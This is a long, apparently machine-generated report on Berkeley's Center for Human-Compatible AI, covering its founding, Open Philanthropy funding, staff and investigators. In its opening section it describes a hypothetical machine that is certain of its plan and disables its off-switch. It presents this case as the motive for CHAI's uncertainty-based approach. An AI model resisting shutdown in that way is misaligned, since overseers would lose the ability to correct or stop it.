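# The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley: Founding, Structure and Philanthropic Funding

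## What CHAI is and who supports it

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, or CHAI, is a group of AI researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science there, founded it in 2016 and still directs it. Its members work mainly on AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from harming people. CHAI's goal, according to its *About* page, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

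The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center that professors set up inside the University of California, Berkeley. It has its own director, staff and website. It is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), a larger group of AI researchers, and also has investigators at other universities. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended most of the funding for CHAI that appears in public records, and its grants for the center go to the university.

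### The idea behind the center

Engineers usually build an AI system to pursue an objective they give it, and they assume that the objective is complete and correct. If it leaves out something people care about, a more capable system can do more damage because it pursues the flawed objective more effectively.

CHAI's researchers want to replace that assumption. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity evaluator's recommendation of the center, describes their alternative in three parts: the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, the machine is uncertain what that future is, and it treats human behavior as evidence. Most of the safety is supposed to come from the uncertainty. A machine that can disable its off-switch has a reason to do so if it is sure its plan is right. If it is unsure, a person reaching for the switch gives it evidence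 about what that person wants, and so a reason to let itself be turned off. In CHAI researchers' formal model of this situation, that incentive weakens as the machine grows surer of itself, or if the person uses the switch more or less at random.

"Provably" is the ambitious word in the mission. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023*, argues that a system's designers must be able to prove it will work in situations they did not expect, because seeming to work is not enough. His example is a result from that year in which CHAI researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a simple strategy that would not fool a human player. This is a good reason not to trust test results, but weaker evidence that anyone can supply the proofs for large neural networks. Much of CHAI's published work is on other topics, such as recommender systems and the social effects of AI.

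Russell was born in England in 1962, studied physics at Oxford, and took his doctorate at Stanford in 1986 before joining the Berkeley faculty. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,500 universities have used. Open Philanthropy backed a center under him partly because of his reputation among AI researchers. His book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, came out in 2019.

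### Who pays, and how a grant reaches the university

CHAI receives money from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their money. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures as a grantmaker, which means it finds and judges projects and may do so with money that belongs to someone else.

Open Philanthropy is easy to confuse with Good Ventures because it began as a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities. In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described it as "kind of a confusing entity". It later became a separate organization. Its head, Alexander Berger (2025), explains in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it stayed independent of Good Ventures largely because it had always hoped to work with many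 donors. But other donors supplied only about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and Tuna chairs it. Berger was still using the name Open Philanthropy in March 2025, so the change to Coefficient Giving came later that year.

The 2021 renewal of CHAI's funding gives a fair picture of the route a grant takes:

1. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff, the grant investigator, examines the case. In 2021 this was Nick Beckstead.
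2. Open Philanthropy recommends a sum, a period and a purpose: here $11,955,246 over five years to UC Berkeley, to support CHAI.
3. Good Ventures makes the award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* has the same sum, an award date of January 2021, and the University of California, Berkeley as the recipient.
4. The university takes in the money and holds it for the center, and CHAI spends it under the university's rules.

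The funders' records support the first three steps. The fourth is a safe inference from the name of the recipient and from Russell's statement that gifts from independent donors support the center. The grant pages do not describe who signs what between the recommendation and the payment, or whether the university gets the money all at once or year by year.

In an August 2016 news item, CHAI wrote that Open Philanthropy had "awarded" its founding grant, whereas Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "recommended" one. CHAI also names Open Philanthropy, but not Good Ventures, as a sponsor. The other sponsors it names are the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology), the Leverhulme Trust (a British foundation) and CITRIS (a University of California research institute). According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, CHAI had received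 over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, and roughly $900,000 from the two other funders it counts.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity separate from the university, also supplies CHAI with staff and services that are hard for the university to provide. Open Philanthropy has recommended grants to BERI for this work, in addition to its grants to the university.

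### AI safety before CHAI

When Open Philanthropy first investigated the field, there was little in it to fund. Its write-up of that investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, puts the annual budgets of the two main groups, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. The largest new sum was $10 million from Elon Musk, which the Future of Life Institute was to distribute to researchers.

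*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on AI Impacts, estimates funding for the whole field by adding up the budgets of groups explicitly trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines.

| Estimated spending, millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Technical research in companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
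| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy, ethics, outreach and training | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The zeros in the first row are a little too low, because the author counted the Oxford institute's work as strategy and left out ordinary computer science on verification and control that might turn out to be relevant. The company figures are guesses that assume $300,000 per researcher. Even so, by this estimate universities spent nothing on technical AI safety as such until 2016, and most of what they spent then came through the Future of Life Institute's grants.

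Researchers were also scarce. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. The post has no comparable count for universities. At the company rate of $300,000 per person, $1.22 million would have paid for about four people. The real number was probably higher because graduate students cost less, but three-year grants do not create permanent jobs.

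Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought the absence of universities was a large part of the problem. In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that few people at the safety organizations had much experience in mainstream AI research, and that the mainstream field gave its researchers little incentive to work on safety. He thought academics were interested, since many strong ones had applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants. But by then Musk was putting his effort and much of his money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size.

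CHAI's founding grant was large for its time. Spread evenly over five years, it came to about $1.1 million a year, close to the estimated spending on all technical safety research at universities in 2016. Funding has since grown substantially. Berger reports that in 2024 Open Philanthropy's technical safety team spent roughly $25 million on better tests for AI agents alone.

### From 2016 to 2026

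- August 2016: Open Philanthropy recommends $5,555,550 over five years, and Berkeley announces the center on the 29th. Two days later Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, describes the grant as the center's primary funding.
- 2017: BERI starts work, and Open Philanthropy supports it in July.
- 2019: Open Philanthropy supports BERI again in January, and later recommends a further $705,000 over two years for its work with CHAI. In November Open Philanthropy recommends $200,000 over two years to the university, for CHAI's graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.
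- January 2021: Good Ventures awards the five-year renewal.
- October 2022: CHAI holds its first workshop with government money, from the National Science Foundation. The 51 participants work on an agenda for provably safe AI.
- May 2023: Russell and his staff publish the progress report for the preceding year.
- April 2024: Open Philanthropy updates the amount of the 2021 grant on its website.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
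- January 2026: five years have passed since the date of the renewal.

In late 2026 Russell is still the director. Mark Nitzberg, who has a doctorate in computer vision and a background in technology companies, is executive director and also heads strategic outreach for BAIR. Sarah Otis is assistant director. CHAI's *Our People* lists all three, but parts of the page are years old. One psychologist's entry still describes her as moving to Princeton in July 2018. Two outside profiles from this year agree on the top two posts. *Stuart Russell*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists him as director, and *Mark Nitzberg*, on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists Nitzberg as executive director.

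The only progress report on the annual-reports menu of CHAI's website dates from May 2023, three and a half years ago. The center is still active. On its current homepage, *Our Research*, CHAI describes itself as part of Berkeley's computer science department and as a lab that develops theory, runs experiments, educates the public and advises on policy. Readers have to piece together its size and output since mid-2023 from other sources.

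### The documents and their authors

Almost everything on record about CHAI's funding comes from the donors or the recipients. Open Philanthropy wrote the grant pages, and Berkeley staff reviewed them before publication. The grant investigator also reviewed the 2019 and 2021 pages but did not write them. The pages are therefore good evidence for amounts, dates and stated purposes, but weaker evidence for anything awkward to either side. Good Ventures' records largely repeat the same text, so they don't independently confirm it.

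Russell and his staff wrote the progress reports, and they had good reason to show donors a productive center. BERI wrote the grant proposal that describes its own services. Journalists who covered the 2016 launch mostly explained Russell's ideas.

Founders Pledge's recommendation of CHAI is not fully independent. Founders Pledge credits current and former Open Philanthropy staff for the expertise and background research behind it and discloses that Open Philanthropy has made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. The recommendation also ends with a message from CHAI's leadership. The most useful document would be an agreement between Good Ventures and the university setting out the terms of the funding, but none has come to light.

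## The 2016 founding grant

### Talks with Russell, 2014 to 2016

Russell discussed AI risk with his future funder two and a half years before the center opened. On February 28, 2014, Alexander Berger, then a research analyst at GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, interviewed him about the possible social effects of AI. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is a summary of the interview, not a transcript, so most of its wording is GiveWell's.

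Russell told them that there was little research on the subject. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", had given him the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. Some AI researchers still considered the worry science fiction, and others saw it as an attack on their field. But he thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for stating the problems precisely enough for researchers to work on them.

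Russell proposed a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers. They would then need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results. At that point, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, might pay for a full research program. He thought money from either agency before a framework existed was "conceivable but unlikely". Russell also suggested other people GiveWell could talk to, including Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who became one of CHAI's co-investigators (the professors who share responsibility for its research).

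These notes already contain some of CHAI's later program. Russell worried about how to give a machine an acceptable way of weighing its options. He also thought verification was critical. In theory, a powerful enough theorem-proving program could examine the design of a superintelligent machine and determine whether it was safe. But experts disagreed about whether people could formally specify what they wanted from such a machine. This is a serious difficulty for the approach, because a proof covers only the properties that someone has formally specified.

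Private donors funded the field before any government program did. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority within its work on global catastrophes. That August, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, which was starting to distribute Elon Musk's $10 million, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015). The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. One was a Berkeley project on machines that learn people's preferences by observing their behavior, which is close to what CHAI set out to do a year later.

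In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, dated April 29, 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be "a major priority for 2016" at Open Philanthropy. He mainly promised staff time. Daniel Dewey would work on the cause full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would both put in significant time. Karnofsky set goals of at least $10 million in grants for each of three other causes (criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity) but none for AI, where he said his team would not necessarily recommend much.

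Karnofsky explained his reasons in the posts that followed. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined "transformative" AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Soon afterwards, he wrote for Open Philanthropy that such AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and listed academic centers among the things his team might fund. He also admitted that few grants were ready to make.

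Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times, but that talks about a new center at Berkeley became more concrete only after it had made AI risk a major priority. The page gives no date for that decision. If the April announcement came soon after it, the center went from a general idea to a public launch in about four months, which is quick for a university and consistent with Russell already having plans. He had also applied for a large NSF grant, in a competition with a May 2 deadline for preliminary proposals.

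### The launch and the press

Berkeley launched the center on Monday, August 29, 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) put that date on its notice of the grant and on *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which refers readers to an article by Jeffrey Norris in the university's news service. One newspaper report implies the 30th, probably because someone miscounted back from the Wednesday it was published.

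Seven professors joined Russell at the launch. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Open Philanthropy listed topics the center might study, including how machines could learn human values from text and video as well as direct observation, and how to handle goals that depend on terms nobody has fully defined, such as "health". It also listed the inconsistency of human values and the trade-offs between different people's interests.

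Russell was more combative than his funder, Open Philanthropy. In the university's article, he said that AI systems had to stay under human control even if they came to exceed human abilities, and that for this "we need cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions". TerraSwarm, a research project in which Abbeel took part, quoted the article in *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy did not mention proofs in its list of topics.

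Journalists were more interested in the ideas than in the money. *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016), in the *Los Angeles Times*, covered the center alongside one that the University of Southern California announced the same week for applying existing AI to social problems such as homelessness. Khan explained Russell's "King Midas problem": Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. She did not mention the grant. Citing unnamed experts, she wrote that the overthrow of humanity by AI appeared "nowhere on the horizon", so readers could easily have wondered why anyone needed the center.

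Carmichael reported the $5.5 million grant in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, for the website Inverse. The headline came from an interview with Selman, who called an arms race in autonomous weapons the most concrete risk he saw. Open Philanthropy's topics for the center did not include weapons. Selman spent much of the rest of the interview on the benefits of AI, such as speech translation and household robots for elderly people. Earlier that year, Karnofsky had written that exaggerated media coverage of AI risk could provoke premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Unlike Selman's answers, the headline is the kind of coverage Karnofsky feared.

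Only the trade press looked closely at the funder. In September, *Inside Philanthropy* reported in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the founding grant was Open Philanthropy's largest for AI so far, out of about $7.5 million in AI grants. Open Philanthropy put the total at about $11 million by the end of the year, so the center had received about half of it. The next largest sum, $2.4 million, went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms.

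### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a center

Open Philanthropy funded a center, rather than giving Russell an ordinary research grant, because it wanted AI safety to become an established academic field. On its grant page, it mentioned an unfinished investigation of how philanthropists had built new fields in the past. Its impression was that new academic centers were "a very common part" of the successful efforts.

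This is limited support, since centers could be just as common in efforts that failed. Testing whether centers help would require comparing successes with failures, or fields that got centers with similar fields that did not. Open Philanthropy cited neither kind of comparison.

Luke Muehlhauser, who carried out the investigation, announced the finished work in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), eight months after the launch. In the full report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that most of the obvious ways of building up a young field "often work". For academic fields he listed centers, workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and open calls for proposals, without ranking them. He looked thoroughly only at bioethics, and he chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk as it looked in mid-2016. So the report gives some reason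 to expect a center to be useful, but hardly any to prefer one to, say, a large fellowship program.

Bioethics is the most encouraging case for CHAI. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and its early staff wrote two of the most influential documents in bioethics. But Muehlhauser writes that the funders also "got lucky". American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, and bioethicists were ready when government commissions and courts began to need experts on it in the 1970s and 1980s.

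AI safety in 2016 looked similar in that few AI researchers were working on it, but it had no counterpart to the commissions and court cases. Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI at that point would probably be unhelpful or worse, so he was not counting on official demand to help the field grow soon.

Muehlhauser's other cases are more relevant to where to put a center than to whether to have one. Advocates of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology came into conflict with scientists in neighboring fields. He thinks this was partly because they sought public attention before doing much technical work, and partly because they disparaged those scientists. Housing AI safety in a leading computer science department, under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was a sensible way to avoid similar conflict.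 Open Philanthropy hoped the center would help in this way, writing that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within AI and machine learning.

### Would researchers come?

Open Philanthropy also expected the center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps to build careers on it. The best evidence in 2016 that researchers wanted to do this work was the response to the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that it chose 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy's staff had seen the applications and, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), were "very pleased" with their overall quality. Evidently more capable people were willing to do this work than the available money could support.

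Not all of the applicants were potential recruits for CHAI, since they included lawyers and economists. A professor who applies for a grant on a new topic also commits much less to it than a student who spends five years on it.

Karnofsky's team had also been asking AI researchers directly. By the time of his post on the subject, they had requested 35 conversations, seeking out skeptics in particular, and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior company researchers. They met fewer strong skeptics than expected. Most of the people they spoke to seemed generally supportive but had not spent much time on the question. The sample leans toward supporters because a few prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being very skeptical declined to talk. It is also easy to agree politely in a private conversation. Still, these interviews are better evidence than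 most funders collect before making a grant, and they make open hostility from the field look unlikely.

Russell's 2014 interview suggests that goodwill had not turned into research because researchers had nearer-term problems to work on and lacked a framework for this one. A center can help with the first difficulty by paying students and postdoctoral researchers to work on safety and giving them colleagues who do the same. Russell told Conn at the launch that he hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and start training them. To develop a framework, he and other researchers had published a paper that month on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to work out a person's goals from what the person does. He said the work was already producing surprising new ideas about what safe AI might look like. His 2014 timetable put a few years of work on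 the framework before the large program, and the center was starting with one promising formal model and a list of open questions.

Open Philanthropy also hoped the grant would let people already committed to AI safety spend more time on it. This could not have mattered much at first, because so few such people worked at universities. Russell and his students were the obvious beneficiaries. The seven other professors all had established research of their own, and Open Philanthropy did not publish how much of their time it expected the grant to fund.

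### Russell as the leader

Open Philanthropy supported Russell because it considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". It also thought he was a good communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

The 2014 interview supports Russell's commitment, since he was making these arguments before Open Philanthropy had spent anything on the subject. He was also on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his reputation is not in doubt. It is unclear how widely Open Philanthropy searched, because it did not name the people it compared him with. Karnofsky had conceded that spring that his team might be in an "echo chamber", its views reinforced by its closest technical advisers and by the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most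 good and was an early source of concern about AI. Russell had ties to that circle as a member of the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which Open Philanthropy had already funded. There may have been no other candidate of his standing in 2016, and the rest of the record makes that plausible. Whether the choice also shaped what the center went on to study is covered in the later discussion of its independence.

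The reasons Open Philanthropy gave on its grant page all concern Russell's priorities and standing. It offered no evidence about his ability to manage a center with groups at three universities, which takes different skills from writing a textbook.

### Who else might have paid

Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew of no other funder that would consider giving the center substantial money in the near future. This was a reasonable assessment of private donors. Musk had moved on to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute had planned to give out about $6 million in its first round, which would leave about $4 million of Musk's gift for everything else it wanted to support. That was too little to fund a center with the budget Russell had in mind.

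But the same grant page includes a possible exception, a National Science Foundation (NSF) *Expeditions in Computing* grant that Russell had applied for. Open Philanthropy described it as worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The ten-year period looks like a mistake, because under the competition's rules the NSF offered up to $2 million a year for five years. At the maximum, the award would have been worth almost twice as much per year as Open Philanthropy's own grant.

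Open Philanthropy decided not to wait because it understood the grants to be very competitive and did not expect a decision until at least a few months after the January 2017 deadline for full proposals. The agency's rules support both reasons. The agency expected to make only two to four awards, and it told applicants to assume a start date about 19 months after the preliminary deadline, in December 2017, so even a successful bid would not have funded the center's first year.

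Russell's bid evidently failed. *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing* (Wright, 2018) lists the three winners, each with $10 million over five years. One was a Berkeley team under Ion Stoica that planned to build secure AI systems for making decisions in real time. The others worked on quantum computing at Chicago and medical imaging at Rice. The agency did not announce which bids it had rejected or at what stage, so it is unclear whether Russell's reached the full proposal stage. The result fits his 2014 prediction that such an agency was unlikely to fund the subject before it had a framework.

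### What the money could buy

Russell estimated that the center, if fully funded, could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years, an average of $1,111,110 a year. It did not explain how it chose the amount or publish a schedule of payments.

| Source | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, for the center | $5,555,550 over five years | $1,111,110 |
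| Leverhulme Trust, for Russell's research | about $1,500,000 over ten years | about $150,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, for Russell's research | about $340,000 | not published |
| DARPA, for Russell's research | about $280,000 | not published |
| NSF, applied for and not won | up to $10 million over five years | up to $2 million |

At that rate the grant covered between 56 and 74 percent of what Russell thought he could use in the first year, and about 16 percent of the eventual $7 million a year.

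Russell's other grants could not close the gap. If he had spent all the money from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA in the first year, along with one year's share of the Leverhulme grant, he would have had about $770,000, enough to reach the lower estimate but not the higher one. But Open Philanthropy understood that most of this money was already committed or soon would be. In reports of the launch, TerraSwarm wrote that additional grants from Leverhulme and the Future of Life Institute would fund the center's research, and Conn also counted DARPA among its funders. Open Philanthropy described all three as existing support for Russell and his students.

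Open Philanthropy also understood that Russell did not intend to launch such a center unless he could raise a good deal of new money. This is the strongest evidence that the grant brought the center into being, but it is the funder's report of Russell's intentions, and an applicant has every reason to tell a funder that its money is essential. The report is still believable because his existing funds were modest and mostly committed, and he had applied to one other large source, which turned him down. Without the grant there would probably have been no center in 2016, but there would still have been research, since Russell and his colleagues had published their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning before the center had spent any of the money.

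The launch may also have come before the money was final. In its review of 2016, Open Philanthropy said it called a grant "recommended" once a grant investigator had proposed it and Cari Tuna and Karnofsky had approved it. The recommendation was still generally conditional on "finalizing a grant agreement" and completing due diligence, so the founding grant probably had a written agreement.

Open Philanthropy could have given more. It recommended over $100 million in grants that year, and covering the full first-year budget would have cost it less than $1 million extra. It did not say why it did not give more, but it said that it had set the level without waiting for the NSF's decision and that long-term support would make it easier for Russell to recruit. A five-year grant below the full budget suits recruitment better than a larger one that runs out sooner, because doctoral students need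 to know that the money will last. At Russell's first-year rate of spending, the grant would have lasted roughly three to four years.

### The forecast

Open Philanthropy was experimenting at the time with recording numerical predictions when it made a grant, so that it could check its judgment later. For CHAI, it recorded a "50% chance that, two years from now," the center would be spending "at least $2 million a year" and that one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the center to have "a reasonably good reputation in the field".

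Both conditions had to hold, so Open Philanthropy must have thought each at least 50 percent likely. The reputation condition was easy to meet, since one favorable adviser was enough and Open Philanthropy chose the advisers. The spending condition was harder because $2 million is 1.8 times the yearly value of the grant, so the center would need to find about $890,000 a year elsewhere or use up the grant early. If it spent $1.5 million in its first year and $2 million in its second, all from the grant, it would have about $685,000 a year left for the last three years.

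Open Philanthropy therefore gave at least even odds that the center would outgrow the grant within two years, though it saw no other donors in sight. The NSF award could have made up the difference, but Open Philanthropy had just described those awards as very competitive. It may have expected new donors to appear once the center existed, or been prepared to add money itself. Either way, it was treating the founding grant as a first installment rather than a full budget. Whether the center reached $2 million is part of the later question of what determined its size.

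## The director, the co-investigators and the groups at other universities

The founding grant went to the University of California, Berkeley, because CHAI is a unit of the university, like a laboratory, and not a separate legal entity. It cannot hold money in its own name or, unlike BERI, employ people itself. No one involved says this about CHAI explicitly, but the records are consistent with it. Good Ventures recorded the university, not CHAI, as the recipient of the 2021 grant, and CHAI gives its address as an office in a campus building on Hearst Avenue.

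CHAI's professors work for their departments, and Russell directs the center in addition to his professorship. Since 2022 he has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, whose first topics were AI, neuroscience and gene editing.

Doctoral students also join through university admissions. According to Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, the admissions committee of BAIR, the larger AI lab that houses the center, included several CHAI investigators and had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI. Students can also join years into a doctorate. Rohin Shah began his in 2014, working on methods for generating computer programs, and moved to CHAI in 2017. Others have one adviser at CHAI and another outside it. Because membership of the center is looser than university enrollment, its members are hard to count.

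CHAI lists three staff members, who run the center. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, came from Amazon, which had bought a company he led that made devices for people with low vision. Sarah Otis is the assistant director. BERI employs J.P. Gonzales, Russell's executive assistant, who handles travel, events and press. Earlier staff included Rosie Campbell, an assistant director who later worked at OpenAI, and Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran partnerships and external relations from 2019 to 2021. Nobody on the current list has Jeanmaire's role.

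### The founders and where they went

Three of the eight founding professors, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, were already working together. They jointly advised a Berkeley doctoral student, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and wrote the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with him. Russell and Dragan also taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI in the spring of 2016, months before the center opened. Dragan was then an assistant professor and Abbeel an associate professor, while the other six founders were full professors.

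The professors from Cornell and Michigan brought related expertise. At Cornell, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. In *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*, a Cornell article, Steele (2016) reported Halpern's comment that computers with plenty of data could estimate probabilities better. Steele added that some of the data might come from watching what people do, as Russell had suggested. At Michigan, Michael Wellman studied markets and games played by software, and Satinder Singh Baveja worked on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. Both subjects are close to CHAI's core problem, in which a machine and a person act together but only the person knows the goal.

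The investigators have moved around since then:

| University | 2016 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Russell, Abbeel, Dragan, Griffiths | Russell, Abbeel, Dragan | Russell, Abbeel, Dragan, Pierson, Chang |
| Cornell | Selman, Halpern | Selman, Halpern | Selman |
| Michigan | Wellman, Baveja | Wellman, Baveja | Wellman, Baveja |
| Princeton | none | Griffiths, Lombrozo | Griffiths, Lombrozo |
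| Total | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The 2026 column follows CHAI's people page. The 2020 names are partly inferred. Russell gave only a total of nine for that year, which matches the eight founders plus Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies learning and reasoning.

CHAI's link to Princeton came about because Tom Griffiths and Lombrozo moved there from Berkeley. Griffiths became a professor of psychology and cognitive science. CHAI's people page still gives Lombrozo's Berkeley title.

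At least three of the founders have held posts at AI companies. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, which overlapped with the center's first year. Baveja became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Dragan became its head of AI safety and alignment in 2024. CHAI mentions only Abbeel's post on its people page, where several of the biographies are years old. Among former students and postdocs, Shah, Michael Dennis and Alex Turner went to Google DeepMind, and Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer went to OpenAI.

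Halpern died in February 2026, aged 72. He had taught at Cornell since 1996 and chaired its computer science department from 2010 to 2014, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026). CHAI no longer lists him. It has added two Berkeley assistant professors to its faculty. Emma Pierson applies machine learning to health care and inequality, and Serina Chang uses AI to study human behavior and public health. Five of the ten investigators are now Berkeley professors, up from three of nine in 2020.

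### Satellite groups and affiliates

In his 2020 report, Russell described CHAI as "a multi-site research center" with branches at Michigan and Cornell, which he also called satellite groups. A satellite group is a CHAI research group at another university, led by a co-investigator there. An affiliate is a researcher formally associated with CHAI's work who is neither an investigator nor on the staff.

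Of the 30 affiliates on CHAI's people page, 14 have posts at Berkeley, in subjects that include philosophy, economics, sociology and business. Others work at universities such as Brown, Oxford and the Sorbonne. At least five are not professors, including the writer Brian Christian and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has served on the California Supreme Court.

People usually seem to become affiliates after contact with the center. Vincent Corruble of the Sorbonne visited in the summer of 2019. Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist from Brussels, worked at CHAI with Dennis on how players in a game can commit themselves to a course of action, and became an affiliate afterward. Campbell was on the staff, and Scott Emmons, another affiliate now at Google DeepMind, did his doctorate under Russell.

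Affiliates' involvement varies. Nika Haghtalab, a Berkeley computer scientist, advises a CHAI doctoral student together with Russell. Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, wrote papers with Dan Hendrycks while he was a CHAI student. Christian attends seminars and workshops, and three people from CHAI gave him detailed comments on his book *The Alignment Problem*. CHAI does not explain on its people page what it expects of affiliates, so a long list of them is poor evidence of how much work they do for the center.

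In 2020 Princeton had as many CHAI investigators as Cornell or Michigan, but Russell did not call it a branch. He gave no reason, but it may be because Griffiths and Lombrozo had been part of the Berkeley group and kept their roles when they left, whereas Cornell and Michigan were in the plan from the start.

### Money for Cornell and Michigan

It is unclear whether any of CHAI's money reached Cornell and Michigan, or how. Open Philanthropy named the four outside professors on its 2016 grant page, but it described the grant as going to UC Berkeley and gave no figure for the other universities. Ten days after the launch, Steele told Cornell's readers that Selman and Halpern had joined a nationwide team, but did not mention any new money for them. The only grant in his article was a separate one from Elon Musk for Selman's project on safer self-driving cars.

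A university that wins a grant can pass part of it to another university through a subaward, a contract for a share of the work. There is no known subaward from Berkeley for CHAI, and no known paper in which a Cornell or Michigan group thanks CHAI for funding. Berkeley may still have made such payments, since private grants leave far fewer public records than government ones.

Large payments to Cornell and Michigan seem unlikely, at least in the early years. An even split of the founding grant among the eight professors would have given each university about $278,000 a year. Together, those shares would have taken half of a grant that already fell short of what Russell thought the center could spend in its first year. The four outside professors also had established research programs and presumably funding for them.

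People could move between universities without any transfer of money to Cornell. Oliver Richardson, one of Halpern's doctoral students, came to CHAI as an intern to work with Adam Gleave, then a Berkeley student. They wanted to use information theory to interpret reward functions, the formulas that measure how well a machine is doing.

### Counting the people

Russell published only one full headcount that is consistent with its date, and it is from September 30, 2020. The two later progress reports have usable figures only for people who joined. The last column below is a count of the names on CHAI's people page in September 2026.

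| | Total, September 2020 | Joined, mid-2020 to end of 2021 | Joined, May 2022 to April 2023 | Listed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty investigators | 9 | none reported | none reported | 10 |
| Affiliates | 18 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Graduate students | about 25 | 8 | 2 | 21 |
| Postdocs and other researchers | about 5 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Staff | 5 | not given | not given | 3 |

The table leaves out interns, of whom CHAI now lists 13, and two "affiliated graduate students" from other universities.

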